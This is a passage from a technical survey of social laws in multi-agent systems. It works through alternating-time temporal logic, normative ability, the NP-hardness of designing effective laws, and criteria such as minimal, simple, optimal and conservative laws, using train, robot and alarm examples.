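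The proof compares a law's effect on a coalition's own strategies with its effect on the possible responses. Suppose coalition A contains every restricted agent. Any strategy that A can still use was available before the law, and it has the same outcomes as before because the agents outside A have the same actions. If it guarantees φ now, it already guaranteed φ before the law. The law therefore gives A no new ability to guarantee φ, and it may remove that ability by deleting the strategies that worked.

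If instead A contains no restricted agent, it keeps all its strategies. The other agents have fewer responses, so each strategy has the same outcomes as before or fewer. If φ held on all of them, it holds on all that remain, so A can still force φ. A may also be able to force φ where it couldn't before, because the law may have removed the responses that led to outcomes where φ fails.

A coalition that includes some of the restricted agents but not others is subject to both effects at once. The train laws, for example, restrict both E and W. The constraint β2 forbids both trains to move, so E loses the power to get into the tunnel. The repaired version of β3 gives E a new power, since E can now ensure that it has the tunnel to itself at some point, but it also takes one away. Without this law, E can ensure that it is in the tunnel exactly two steps after the start (○○inE). With it, E has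 to let W go first if both trains move at the first step.

Wu and colleagues also explain how a law can create a power for a coalition A that lacks one of the agents in R, the set the law restricts. In their case, A cannot force the outcome alone but could if the agents in R joined it. The law obliges those agents to play their part in the joint strategy, so A can rely on them. In the alarm game, for example, X and Y can together force the alarm by both picking 0. Once a law requires X to pick 0, Y can force the alarm alone by picking 0 too.

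The rule implies that a law can take a power from A only if it restricts at least one member of A, and can give A a power only if it restricts at least one agent outside A. The examples from Alechina and colleagues fit this, since the law against road races restricts members of D and the law that lets an ambulance park restricts the other drivers. Alechina and colleagues observe that a law made for a permission *may* restrict agents outside the coalition. If the coalition doesn't already have the power, the law must restrict at least one of them.

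A designer who wants to disarm one group therefore has to check which others the law has strengthened. How many coalitions this concerns depends on how many agents the law restricts. With ten agents there are 1,024 coalitions, including the empty one:

| Agents restricted | Coalitions that can only lose | Coalitions that can only gain | Coalitions that can do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 512 | 0 |
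| 2 | 256 | 256 | 512 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1,022 |

When the law restricts all ten agents, the only coalition that contains them all is the coalition of everyone, and the only one that contains none of them is the empty coalition. Van der Hoek and colleagues covered these two cases in 2007, in a lemma about which formulas stay true when a law is introduced. The coalition of everyone can force what happens on *some* path, and the empty coalition what happens on *every* path. A law never adds paths, so it cannot give a power to the coalition of everyone or take one from the empty coalition. The lemma applies to every law, because the rule remains correct if the designer counts an unrestricted agent as restricted. But the lemma does not cover single agents or ordinary groups. To learn that Y cannot lose any power when the law restricts only X, the designer needs the general rule.

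The rule can fail if φ itself includes a claim about what a coalition can force. In the alarm game, take the formula ⟨⟨Y⟩⟩○¬⟨⟨Y⟩⟩○alarm, which means that Y can make sure that, at the next step, Y is unable to force the alarm. Without a law, the formula is true because Y can never force the alarm. When the law forbids X to pick 1, Y can force the alarm in every state, so the formula becomes false. Y has "lost" a power, although the law doesn't restrict Y, because the law has made the inner formula ¬⟨⟨Y⟩⟩○alarm false. Wu and colleagues show that the rule extends to nested formulas if every coalition in them contains all the restricted agents, or if every coalition contains none. Negation swaps the two cases, so if a law can only make a formula false, it can only make the formula's negation true, and vice versa.

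### A power that nobody uses

Some powers are valuable even if nobody exercises them, and a designer might want to preserve such a power while guaranteeing that it stays unused. Van der Hoek and colleagues give a formula for which this is impossible:

¬p ∧ ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇p.

The formula can be true in a single state. At the start, train E is not in the tunnel but can get there, so the formula is true if p stands for inE. As the objective of a social law, though, the formula has to hold in every state that the agents can reach through permitted actions. The first half then means that p never happens, and the second half means that agent i always has a strategy that leads to p using only permitted actions.

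No reasonable constraint can keep p false in every reachable state and also leave i able to force p to become true. If one did, i would have a strategy in the starting state of the constrained model whose every outcome contains a state where p is true. At least one such outcome exists, because a reasonable constraint never stops the system. The agents could therefore reach a state where p is true, which violates the first requirement. The same argument applies to a coalition in place of i, and to any choice of forbidden actions.

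A law that deletes actions cannot leave agents with a power in a state where using it would be a violation. For example, a railway may want passengers to be able to stop the train but never to do so for fun. If a law deletes the action of pulling the emergency brake in every state, passengers lose the power to stop the train. If it leaves the action in place, the train may stop at any time. A law can also delete the action only in states without an emergency. In a suitable model, this achieves the objective "if there is a fire, passengers can stop the train at the next step, and otherwise the brake is off", and passengers keep the power in the states where they are meant to use it.

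The impossibility and the alarm game together show how powers relate to events under a law that deletes actions. If a law guarantees that p never happens, no coalition can force p, not even all the agents together. But p may still happen often under a law that only guarantees that A cannot force it.

### What a group can force while everyone obeys

People who obey a rule against pulling a train's brake are still able to stop the train, even though it does not stop while they obey. The formula ¬p ∧ ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇p cannot express this because both halves refer to the constrained model. One half should refer to what the agents are able to do, and the other to what happens as long as they obey.

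Wooldridge and van der Hoek (2005), in *On obligations and normative ability*, work with a notion of ability that depends on a law. A coalition's *normative ability* is what it can force while the agents obey a given law. Wu and colleagues take from them the word "conformant" for strategies and paths that use only permitted actions. Let ⟨⟨β : A⟩⟩φ mean that A has a strategy conforming to β such that φ holds on every outcome in which the other agents conform as well. For a purely temporal φ, this is the same as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ in the constrained model S † β. The law is now part of the formula, so a single formula can combine both kinds of ability:

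⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇p ∧ ⟨⟨β : ∅⟩⟩□¬p.

The formula means that i can bring about p, but p never happens as long as everyone obeys β. It is true, for example, when passengers can pull the brake but a rule forbids it. The guarantee now depends on everyone obeying the law, so the designer has to consider what happens when someone breaks it.

In the alarm game, suppose β forbids X to pick 1 but X is still physically able to. Then Y has the normative ability to force the alarm but not the ordinary ability. Y's new power depends entirely on X obeying β, and Y loses it the first time X picks 1.

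#### Obligation

When the formula includes a law, obligation and permission become special cases of what agents can force. Under a law β, φ is obligatory if the empty coalition can force it, and permissible if all the agents together can. *A temporal logic of normative systems* (2009), by Ågotnes, van der Hoek, Wooldridge and two colleagues, also covers the operators for obligation and permission. By the preservation lemma, a stricter law can only add obligations and remove permissions.

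Obligation in this sense belongs to the law as a whole, not to any particular agent. If β forbids X to pick 1 and Y to pick 0, silence is obligatory, but the formula does not show who owes it to whom. Every inevitable fact also counts as obligatory, since whatever is true on all paths is true on all the permitted ones.

*Obligations vs. Abilities of Agents via Deontic ATL* (Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2004) keeps obligation separate from the list of forbidden actions. It adds to the game model relations like those in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, which link each state to the states that are acceptable relative to it. It also adds operators to ATL for obligation and for unconditionally permitted properties. The resulting language can express that an agent ought to achieve something but is unable to. In the alarm game without a law, for example, if silence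 is the only acceptable state, then silence is obligatory but neither X nor Y can ensure it.

#### The social contract

Wooldridge and van der Hoek present their work as a step towards a logical analysis of the social contract, the idea in political philosophy that the members of a society each give up some freedom on the understanding that the others do the same. Normative ability makes it possible to calculate what each member gives up and receives.

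For train E and the repaired β3, the calculation has four cases, depending on which trains obey the part of the law that applies to them. The table shows what E can force from the starting state:

| Who obeys | Be in the tunnel after exactly two steps | Be in the tunnel at some point | Be alone in the tunnel at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | yes | yes | no |
| Only E | no | no | no |
| Only W | yes | yes | yes |
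| Both | no | yes | yes |

If both E and W obey the law, rather than neither, E can no longer enter the tunnel whenever it chooses, but it gains a guarantee of safe passage. If only E obeys, it is worse off than with no law, because W can enter the tunnel and stay there while E waits outside forever. *Big, but not unruly* (2014) extends ATL with an operator suited to this case, which expresses what a coalition has a strategy to achieve if all its own members comply with a given normative system.

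The general rule explains the whole table. E's obedience restricts only E, so it can only reduce E's powers, while W's obedience restricts only W, so it can only add to E's powers. Any powers E gains from the contract therefore come from W's obedience, and any it loses come from its own. E has the most powers when W obeys the law and E does not, although E may then cause a crash if it uses its freedom to rush into the tunnel. The same reasoning applies to any agent under any law of this form, whatever the objective. An agent may have reason to want a law in force because it benefits from the law, but in terms of power alone it never has a reason to obey that law.

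## How hard it is to find a law that works

Checking whether a given social law works is easier than finding one. Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge call the check the *effectiveness* problem. To solve it, the designer deletes the forbidden actions from the model and runs the ATL algorithm on ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□φ, where φ is the objective. This takes polynomial time in the size of the model and the length of φ. A designer who has an objective but no law faces two harder problems. *Feasibility* is the problem of deciding whether any reasonable constraint is effective for the objective, and *synthesis* is the problem of producing one.

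The designer could try every constraint. In each of the states q0 to q7, a train can move or idle, and a reasonable constraint allows one of these actions or both, which gives three options. In the crash state q8, a train can only idle, so the constraint has only one option there. Two trains and eight states make 16 independent choices, so there are 3¹⁶ = 43,046,721 constraints. A computer that checks a million per second would check them all in about 43 seconds.

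With a third train, if a crash between any two trains stops all three, there are 20 states without a crash and therefore 3⁶⁰ constraints, about 4 × 10²⁸. Trying them all at the same speed would take more than a quadrillion years. Whether a designer can do better than trial and error depends on the objective.

### Objectives that one path can satisfy

Suppose the objective φ is propositional, such as ¬crash, meaning that it contains only basic facts and no coalitions or temporal operators. Then an effective constraint exists exactly when all the agents together can keep φ true forever from the initial state.

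For one direction of the proof, suppose some reasonable constraint is effective. Every agent always has an action left, so the constrained model has at least one infinite path from the initial state, and φ is true at every state on it. The same path exists in the original model, and the agents can follow it together.

For the other direction, suppose the agents together can keep φ true. The shrinking computation for "always" then ends with a set of states that contains the initial state. In each state of the set, φ is true and some joint action keeps the system in the set. The designer picks one such joint action per state and forbids each agent every action except its part in it. The system can then follow only one path from the initial state, and φ is true in every state on that path.

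Both feasibility and synthesis are therefore in P for propositional objectives. For the trains, the computation keeps all eight crash-free states, because two idling trains never collide. If the designer picks "both idle" everywhere, the law is β2, which never lets a train leave its starting point. Picking joint actions that take the trains through the tunnel in turn gives a more useful law. Either way, the method leaves each agent only one action in each state of the set, which is usually far stricter than necessary. Shi and Naumov (2025) prove in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* that finding a law with as few bans as possible is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems), even when the agents act only once.

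The same reasoning settles the case of a single strategic prohibition. Let φ be propositional again, and let the objective be that coalition A cannot force φ to happen eventually, ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ, in the starting state. This is feasible exactly when some path from the start avoids φ:

- If a constraint achieves the prohibition, then some outcome of any strategy of A avoids φ, and this outcome is also a path in the original model.
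- If some path avoids φ, then all the agents together can keep φ false. The construction above gives a law under which φ never happens, and A cannot force something that never happens.

The condition doesn't mention A, so the same law takes the power away from every coalition. It also does so in every state the agents can still reach. A designer can therefore always achieve such a prohibition unless φ is inevitable, but this law does it by preventing φ altogether. To find out whether a milder law would work, the designer has to specify what the other agents should still be able to do.

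Finding a law for a single permission is just as easy. The objective ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ, required only at the start, is feasible exactly when some path reaches φ, because the designer can oblige everyone to follow that path.

This approach fails when the objective requires a real choice. For example, a designer may want E to be able to decide in q0 whether to approach the tunnel:

⟨⟨E⟩⟩○waitingE ∧ ⟨⟨E⟩⟩○awayE.

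The formula is true without a law, but no law that leaves a single path can satisfy it. The designer also cannot work towards a solution by adding one ban after another, because a new ban can create one power the objective requires and destroy another.

### Why the general problem is NP-complete

Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge prove that feasibility is NP-complete for arbitrary ATL objectives. Membership in NP is the easier part of the proof. A constraint is a list of forbidden actions with at most one entry for each action in each state, so it is no longer than the model. A computer can check in polynomial time whether the constraint is reasonable and effective.

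The proof that the problem is as hard as any in NP translates a standard NP-complete problem, the Hamiltonian cycle problem, into it. Given a set of points joined by arrows, a Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip along the arrows that visits every point exactly once, and the Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide whether one exists. For example, if three points are joined by the arrows 1→2, 1→3, 2→3, 3→2 and 3→1, the only Hamiltonian cycle goes from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1.

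The corresponding game model has one agent, which starts at point 1 and chooses an arrow at each step. The model also has a second copy of point 1, called the end. Arrows back to point 1 lead to the end instead, where the agent can only stay.

| State | Where the agent can go |
|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 or the end |
| end | the end |

The objective requires that, from the start, every path eventually visits every other point and the end:

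at1 → (⟨⟨∅⟩⟩◇at2 ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩◇at3 ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩◇end).

The agent has two actions in state 1 and two in state 3, so there are nine reasonable constraints:

| | From 3 only to 2 | From 3 only to the end | From 3 to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From 1 only to 2** | never reaches the end | effective | may never reach the end |
| **From 1 only to 3** | never reaches the end | misses 2 | may fail in either way |
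| **From 1 to either** | never reaches the end | may miss 2 | may fail in either way |

The only effective constraint permits exactly the arrows of the Hamiltonian cycle.

A similar argument works for any number of points. If a Hamiltonian cycle exists, the designer permits only its arrows, and the agent visits every point and then reaches the end. Conversely, suppose some constraint is effective, and let the agent pick one permitted arrow at each point and use it on every visit. Because the constraint is effective, the resulting path visits every point and reaches the end. The path cannot return to a point before reaching the end, because the agent would then repeat the same loop forever. It therefore visits each point exactly once, and since the end stands for point 1, it is a Hamiltonian cycle. The model has only one more state than the graph has points, so a fast method for feasibility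 would give a fast method for Hamiltonian cycles.

Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge's objective needs a small correction. It requires the agent to visit every point eventually from *every* reachable state, including the end. An agent at the end never leaves, so no constraint is effective, even for graphs that have a Hamiltonian cycle. The condition "at1 →" used here repairs the proof by limiting the requirement to the start.

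The unrestricted requirement does work if the model is the graph itself, without a separate end. If the agent again uses one permitted arrow at each point, its path eventually settles into a loop. The law guarantees that the agent will visit every point from anywhere on the loop, so the loop contains every point. The loop passes through each point only once, so it is a Hamiltonian cycle.

Deleting the arrow 1→2 shows where the difficulty comes from. The agent must then go from 1 to 3, and no Hamiltonian cycle exists. If the law makes the agent go from 3 to 2, it alternates between 2 and 3 forever, and if the law makes it go from 3 to the end, it never visits 2. A law with memory could send the agent to 2 on its first visit to 3 and to the end on its second, but a fixed list of forbidden actions has to treat both visits the same way.

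The proof needs only one agent, so the difficulty doesn't depend on coalitions or conflicts between agents. The objective combines strategic prohibitions. For a single agent i, "every path eventually visits 2" means the same as ¬⟨⟨i⟩⟩□¬at2, "i cannot avoid 2 for ever". Each prohibition is easy to achieve on its own, since the designer only needs a path to that point, but achieving all of them with one law is NP-hard.

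A designer who could decide feasibility quickly could also find laws quickly. For each action in each state, the designer checks whether the objective would still be feasible if the law forbade that action. If so, the designer forbids it and continues with the smaller model. If not, the action stays, because every effective law for the current model must permit it. At the end, an effective law still exists but no further ban is compatible with the objective, so the bans already made form an effective law. For the two trains, this takes at most 32 checks after the initial check that a law exists. Synthesis is therefore harder than feasibility by at most a polynomial factor, although this method forbids as much as it can.

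### Laws with conditions

In SLAM, where a law attaches a formula rather than a list of states to an action, deciding whether a suitable law exists is also NP-complete. Galimullin and Kuijer prove hardness by a translation from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses such as "p or q or not r" with "and", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

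Membership in NP is harder to prove than it is for lists. A computer can check a proposed law in polynomial time, but the law's length must also be polynomial in the size of the model, and nothing so far limits the length of its conditions. The only laws that work might have conditions exponentially longer than the model.

To rule this out, Galimullin and Kuijer determine which states a condition can distinguish. A *bisimulation* is a relation between states that behave alike. The usual bisimulation for ATL ignores the names of actions because ATL formulas don't mention them, but the names matter for laws. Suppose that in state s the action "left" leads to a state where p is true and "right" leads to one where p is false, and that in state t the two actions are swapped. The agent can choose whether p will be true in both cases, so no ATL formula distinguishes s from t. But if a law forbids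 "right", the agent can make p true from s but not from t.

The new bisimulation therefore treats two states as equivalent only if three conditions hold:

- The same basic facts are true in both.
- Every agent whose choice makes a difference has the same actions in both.
- When those agents choose the same actions in both states, the next states are again equivalent, whatever the remaining agents do.

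An algorithm computes the groups of equivalent states by starting from a rough division and splitting groups until no further split is needed. Along the way, it builds a formula that singles out each group. There are at most as many groups as states, and the formulas have polynomial size if repeated parts are counted once. A law can then give the condition for each action by listing the groups where the action is permitted. So if a suitable law exists, a short one also exists, and a computer can check it in polynomial time.

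Synthesis stays in NP even when the goal formula contains several unknown laws, such as one for rush hour and one for the night, and sets requirements for each law and for their combinations. Galimullin and Kuijer expect synthesis to become far harder when goals and laws can depend on the system's history.

### Small repairs to a model

A designer may also want to change an existing system as little as possible. Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Changing the Rules of the Game*, study this with a logic called LAMB, which describes changes to a game model such as redirecting a transition. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some sequence of changes of total size at most *n* makes a given formula true. Membership in NP again follows from guessing a solution and checking it, because LAMB formulas, like those of ATL and SLAM, can be checked in polynomial time. The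 guess may be as long as *n*, so the time is polynomial in *n* rather than in its number of digits.

Their hardness proof uses a model with one agent and one state, where every basic fact is false, and a 3-SAT formula as the goal. LAMB can change facts as well as transitions, so a successful repair makes some of the facts true, which gives an assignment that satisfies the formula. This establishes NP-completeness for LAMB as a whole, but we can conclude little about social laws from it, because the proof doesn't depend on any action or transition. A designer who can change facts could also "prevent" a train crash by relabelling the crash state, without restricting what the trains can do.

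ATL-D, a logic of granting and revoking actions that Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026) present in *I Would If I Could*, is more relevant to social laws. They prove that the bounded problem is NP-complete whether the designer may grant actions, revoke them, or do both. For revoking, hardness also follows from the model for Hamiltonian cycles. Each state in that model has its own basic fact, so the designer can refer to any state by a formula and write any constraint as a list of revoked actions. When *n* is large enough to allow every such list, the bounded problem is the same as feasibility.

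For granting, the proof translates 3-SAT into a model with a chain of states, one for each clause. From each clause the agent can choose one of its three parts, which leads to the state of the variable concerned. There the agent can initially go nowhere, but the designer may grant it an action that leads to "true", one that leads to "false", or both. The goal requires each clause to have a part whose variable leads to the value that the part needs and not to the other. For the formula

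(p₁ or p₂ or p₃) and (not p₁ or not p₃ or p₄),

the designer can grant the action leading to "true" for p₂ and p₄.

As printed, the goal doesn't enforce this for every clause. It requires only that the agent has a strategy for staying in the chain forever while visiting only clauses that have a suitable part. But the designer may also grant an action that keeps the agent at the first clause. The agent then never has to visit the others, and the designer can satisfy the goal even if the clauses contradict each other. One can fix this by giving each clause its own basic fact and requiring, for every clause, that the agent can reach it and find a suitable part there. With this change the translation is correct, so the theorem still holds.

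### Large systems and the MOCHA model checker

All these results state running time in terms of the size of a model written out in full, which grows exponentially with the number of agents and the number of state variables. Model checkers such as MOCHA therefore take a shorter description as input. *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking* (van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge, 2006) explains a simplified version of MOCHA's input language. Each agent is a module that controls some true-or-false variables, and the values of all the variables together make up the state. A module acts through guarded commands, each consisting of a condition, called the guard, and an instruction for changing the module's variables. At each step, the module carries out one command whose guard is true. If no guard is true, its variables keep their values.

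To translate the trains, the designer gives each train two variables, one for waiting and one for being in the tunnel. A train is away when both are false. Each train needs four commands: approach the tunnel, enter it, leave it and idle. The designer imposes a law by strengthening the guards. For the repaired version of β3, these are the guards that change:

| Command | Guard without a law | Guard with the law |
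|---|---|---|
| E enters | E is waiting | E is waiting and W is away |
| W enters | W is waiting | W is waiting and E is not in the tunnel |
| E idles | always true | not (E is in the tunnel and W is not) |
| W idles | always true | not (W is in the tunnel and E is not), and not (both are waiting) |

MOCHA can then determine whether the law is effective by checking whether ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□O3 is true in the new description. For a propositional objective φ, the designer can also test feasibility by checking whether ⟨⟨E,W⟩⟩□φ is true in the description without a law.

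For other objectives, a designer can turn the search for a law into a checking problem by adding a legislator, an extra agent that chooses a constraint at the first step, while the trains wait, and never acts again. The guards of the trains then depend on its choice. A law is feasible exactly when the legislator can make ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□φ true at the next step. But the state must now record which constraint the legislator chose. For the two trains, this turns the nine original states into 9 × 3¹⁶, or about 387 million, so the search is still hard because the model is much larger.

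With more trains, the gap between the description and the model grows quickly. Assume again that any crash stops every train:

| Trains | Commands | States without a crash | Entries in one constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 40 | 6,144 | 61,440 |
| 30 | 120 | about 17 billion | about 515 billion |

Each entry records which actions the law still allows one train in one state. For ten trains, the number of possible constraints has more than 29,000 digits. For thirty, even listing a single constraint's entries is impractical. A bound that is polynomial in the number of states is therefore of little practical help to a designer who starts from 120 commands.

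Van der Hoek and colleagues show in the 2006 paper that checking an ATL formula against such a description is EXPTIME-complete. To prove hardness, they use a game in which two players take turns changing at most one of their own true-or-false variables, and a player wins by making a given formula true. Deciding whether the second player has a winning strategy is EXPTIME-complete, and the game needs only three modules, one for each player and one to keep track of whose turn it is. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of variables and does not require many agents. To show that the problem is no harder than this, they translate the system into an ATL formula of polynomial length that is true only in models where the agents have the same abilities as in the system.

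Checking whether a law is effective is easy for listed models but EXPTIME-hard for models described compactly. For a law that forbids nothing, the check amounts to checking an ATL formula, which is already EXPTIME-hard for compact models. EXPTIME-complete problems, unlike NP-complete ones, are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm. Ågotnes and colleagues find a similar range in their logic of normative systems. They distinguish four checking problems, depending on whether the model is listed or described compactly and whether the normative systems are given, and the complexity ranges from P-complete to EXPTIME-hard.

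One way to limit the computation is to search only for laws that can be written as short additions to the guards. If a law's length may be at most a fixed polynomial in the length of the description, there are exponentially many candidates, and checking each takes exponential time. Checking them all still takes exponential time, so searching for a short law is in EXPTIME, the same class as checking one. But the search finds nothing if every effective law needs longer conditions.

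## Choosing among laws that work

When one law can achieve an objective, others usually can too. When both trains are waiting, the repaired version of β3 lets W enter the tunnel first, and its mirror image lets E enter first. Both laws are effective for O3, the objective that the trains never crash and that each can always get round the circuit. A designer needs a further criterion to choose between such laws.

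### Minimal laws

One standard is to forbid no more than necessary. In *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) use "useful" in the earlier sense, for laws that let every agent reach its goals, but describe those goals without temporal logic. A useful law is *minimal* if lifting one or more of its bans would always make it no longer useful. The argument for this standard, first made in *Minimal Social Laws* (1998), is that it leaves an agent more actions to choose from if its goals or abilities change later.

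In the test case, robots travel round a ring of stations. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring station or stays put, and it can see whether the two stations on either side of it are free. A law that makes every robot move clockwise at every step is useful but not minimal. A freer law lets a robot stay put unless another robot is directly behind it, and lets it move anticlockwise if the two stations behind it are free. Clockwise moves remain legal everywhere, so every robot can still reach every station. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that this second law prevents collisions and is minimal.

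The repaired β3 is not minimal for O3. It forbids eight actions, and four are enough:

- In q5, where both trains are waiting, E may not move and W may not idle.
- In q6 and q7, where one train is in the tunnel and the other is waiting, the train inside may not idle.

The waiting train may enter in q6 and q7 because the other train leaves at the same step. This is the *lenient* law with W first. Its mirror image, with E first, makes E move and W idle in q5. Every law effective for O3 forbids at least four actions, and only these two forbid exactly four. Minimality therefore removes unnecessary bans but does not determine which train goes first.

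Minimality also doesn't make up for a weak objective. O1 only rules out crashes, and one minimal law for it forbids each train to move in q0. Lifting either of these two bans makes a crash possible, but with both in place the trains never leave their starting points, as under β2.

In Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's model, each agent knows only its own state. This makes it NP-hard to decide whether a law stays useful when the designer lifts one particular ban, because the other agents may have to plan without knowing how the newly freed agent will behave. In a game model, where all agents see the whole state, one run of the ATL algorithm is enough to decide this.

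Even so, lifting bans one at a time may not lead to a minimal law. In the alarm game, suppose the objective is that neither X nor Y can force silence. A law that makes both pick 0 achieves this, since the alarm always sounds. If the designer lifts the ban on either agent alone, that agent can force silence by picking 1. But lifting both bans restores the original game, in which neither agent can force silence, so the law is not minimal even though neither ban can be lifted alone.

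Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case in which each of two agents has one fixed plan. The resulting law forbids only the actions that could stop the other agent from following its plan.

### Simple laws

Bench-Capon's point that agents must be able to tell whether they are complying also matters when choosing a law. For example, drivers on a country road at night may not see whether anything is coming towards them. A complete ban on overtaking is stricter than a ban that applies only when there is oncoming traffic, but these drivers can follow it more easily.

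To compare how simple laws are, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz group an agent's states by which actions the law permits in them. One law is *simpler* than another if its groups can be formed by merging some of the other law's groups. On the ring, the clockwise law puts all states in one group and the freer law puts them in three, so the clockwise law is simpler. No law for the ring is both minimal and as simple as possible.

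Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that a law for robots on a square grid can be both simple and minimal when the robots cannot see their surroundings. Suppose up to 4(n − 1) robots start at different points on the border of an n by n grid. The law requires them to travel down the left side and along the bottom, then lets them choose freely between "up" and "left" in most of the remaining grid until they reach the top left corner. Every lap takes 4(n − 1) steps, whichever route a robot takes, so robots that start at different points of the lap never meet.

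For the trains, the *rigid* law with W first is much simpler than the lenient one. It makes both trains move at every step, except that E idles in q5. The system runs through q0 and q5, then repeats q6, q4 and q1 forever, which satisfies O3. W needs no information about E, and E only has to recognise q5. But the law forbids 16 actions, one for each train in each of the eight states other than the crash state. No simpler law works, because if each train had the same permitted actions in all eight states, either both could move in q5 and crash, or one could never move.

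Finding simple laws is hard in general. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that deciding whether a useful law with a single group per agent exists is NP-hard, even for two agents with one goal each. The proof again uses 3-SAT, with each action standing for a variable or its negation. Because the law must permit the same actions everywhere, the permitted actions amount to a truth assignment. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if agents can block each other but not otherwise change the results of each other's actions, and if few actions are available in every state.

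### Weighing objectives against costs

Minimality treats all bans alike and the objective as all or nothing. Ågotnes and Wooldridge, in *Optimal Social Laws* (2010), let the designer put a value on each of several objectives and a cost on each forbidden transition. The utility of a law is

(sum of the values of the objectives it achieves) − (sum of the costs of the transitions it forbids),

and a law is *optimal* if no other law has higher utility.

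Ågotnes (2012), in *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example in which a small system sends and receives messages. The designer has seven objectives worth 216 in total and can forbid any of four transitions, so there are 16 laws:

| Transitions forbidden | Objectives achieved | Value | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| The two cheapest | 3 | 143 | 6 | 137 |
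| The three cheapest | 5 | 181 | 44 | 137 |
| All four | 7 | 216 | 114 | 102 |

The second and third laws are both optimal. The only law that achieves all seven objectives is worse than having no law.

These objectives are formulas of CTL, which cannot express O3 exactly because it has no notation for coalitions. "On some path, E gets into the tunnel" is too weak, as in the Gigamax example, and "on every path, E gets into the tunnel" is too strong because it requires E to go in.

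Finding an optimal law is complete for FP^NP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can call a subroutine that answers NP questions in a single step. The search takes only polynomial time if the designer divides the states into good and bad, and values only laws under which the agents can reach all the good states and none of the bad. For the general case, Ågotnes and Wooldridge translate the problem into an integer linear program, a standard form of optimisation problem for which good software exists.

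### Changing as little as possible

In *Conservative Social Laws* (2012), Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge observe that people accept a law more readily if it changes little. A *conservative* law is an effective law that minimizes the distance between the original system and the system under the law. Objectives are again expressed in CTL, and laws delete transitions.

The obvious distance is the number of deleted transitions. This is close to minimality, but it can also rank two laws when neither includes all of the other's bans. But it can count changes that make no difference. Suppose an administrator lends a laptop to a director or to one of three teachers, and the teachers can pass it among themselves. The formulas record only whether a teacher has it. Forbidding the administrator to hand it to the first teacher deletes a transition, but every CTL formula that was true before is still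 true.

The designer can instead list *features*, properties of the existing system worth keeping, and measure a law's distance from that system by how many of them it destroys. The designer can also rank the features, so that the distance depends only on the most important one lost. In the laptop example, the objective is that the director never has a choice about what to do with the laptop, and the top-ranked feature is that the laptop can always get back to the administrator. A law that makes the director keep the laptop destroys this feature, so it is further from the existing system than any law that destroys only lower-ranked ones.

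Ågotnes and colleagues also propose requirements for distances. One is that adding a second law to the first should never bring the system closer to its original form. They state that counting lost features meets this requirement, but it can fail to. Suppose the only feature counted is that E may leave its starting point at the next step if and only if W may. Forbidding E to leave removes this feature, so the distance is 1. Forbidding W to leave as well restores the feature, and the distance returns to 0.

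Finding a conservative law is NP-hard, as is deciding feasibility. Given a list of features, a computer can find the smallest possible loss by binary search, using about ten calls to an NP subroutine for a thousand features.

### Four train laws compared

Which of the four train laws is best depends on the standard used. Suppose E is an express. Forbidding it to move in some state costs 10, forbidding W to move costs 4, and forbidding either train to idle costs 1. O3 is worth 30. The designer also wants to keep one feature of the existing system: whenever E is waiting, there is a path on which it is in the tunnel at the next step.

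| Law | Actions forbidden | Transitions deleted | Groups of states (E, W) | Features lost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, W first | 4 | 7 | 3, 2 | 1 | 17 |
| Lenient, E first | 4 | 7 | 2, 3 | 0 | 23 |
| Rigid, W first | 16 | 24 | 2, 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Rigid, E first | 16 | 24 | 1, 2 | 0 | 11 |

Minimality and the count of deleted transitions favour the lenient laws, and simplicity favours the rigid ones, but none of the three determines which train goes first. The feature puts E first but does not distinguish the lenient law from the rigid one. Only the optimal standard selects a single law, the lenient one with E first, and no other constraint does better at these prices. This result depends on the prices, and if delays to W were the expensive ones, the same calculation would put W first.

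### How much depends on each agent

Two laws may work equally well when everyone obeys but differ in how much they depend on each agent's obedience. Ågotnes, van der Hoek, Tennenholtz and Wooldridge, in *Power in Normative Systems* (2009), measure this with the Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting. For each agent, they count the groups of other agents for which the objective fails if only the group obeys but holds if the agent obeys too. An agent's index is its count divided by the sum of all agents' counts.

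Suppose three robots share a corridor. Robot 1 is so wide that it jams the corridor by itself, and robots 2 and 3 jam it if they both enter. A law forbids each robot to enter. The corridor is then sure to stay clear exactly when robot 1 and at least one of the others obey.

| Robot | Groups of others for which it is decisive | Count | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2}, {3}, {2, 3} | 3 | 3/5 |
| 2 | {1} | 1 | 1/5 |
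| 3 | {1} | 1 | 1/5 |

A designer can use the index to find single points of failure. Here the corridor can jam whenever robot 1 disobeys, but the law still works if either of the others does. The index is hard to calculate for many agents because each additional agent doubles the number of groups. The problem is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of an NP-complete problem.

The law for the corridor isn't minimal, because the ban on robot 3 is unnecessary if the other two obey. Without that ban, robots 1 and 2 each have an index of 1/2, and the corridor can jam if either disobeys. Every minimal law can fail when a single restricted agent ignores its bans, because the remaining bans form a smaller law, which by the definition of minimality doesn't work. A designer who expects some disobedience therefore has a reason to keep bans that would be unnecessary if everyone obeyed.

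### When only the agents know the costs

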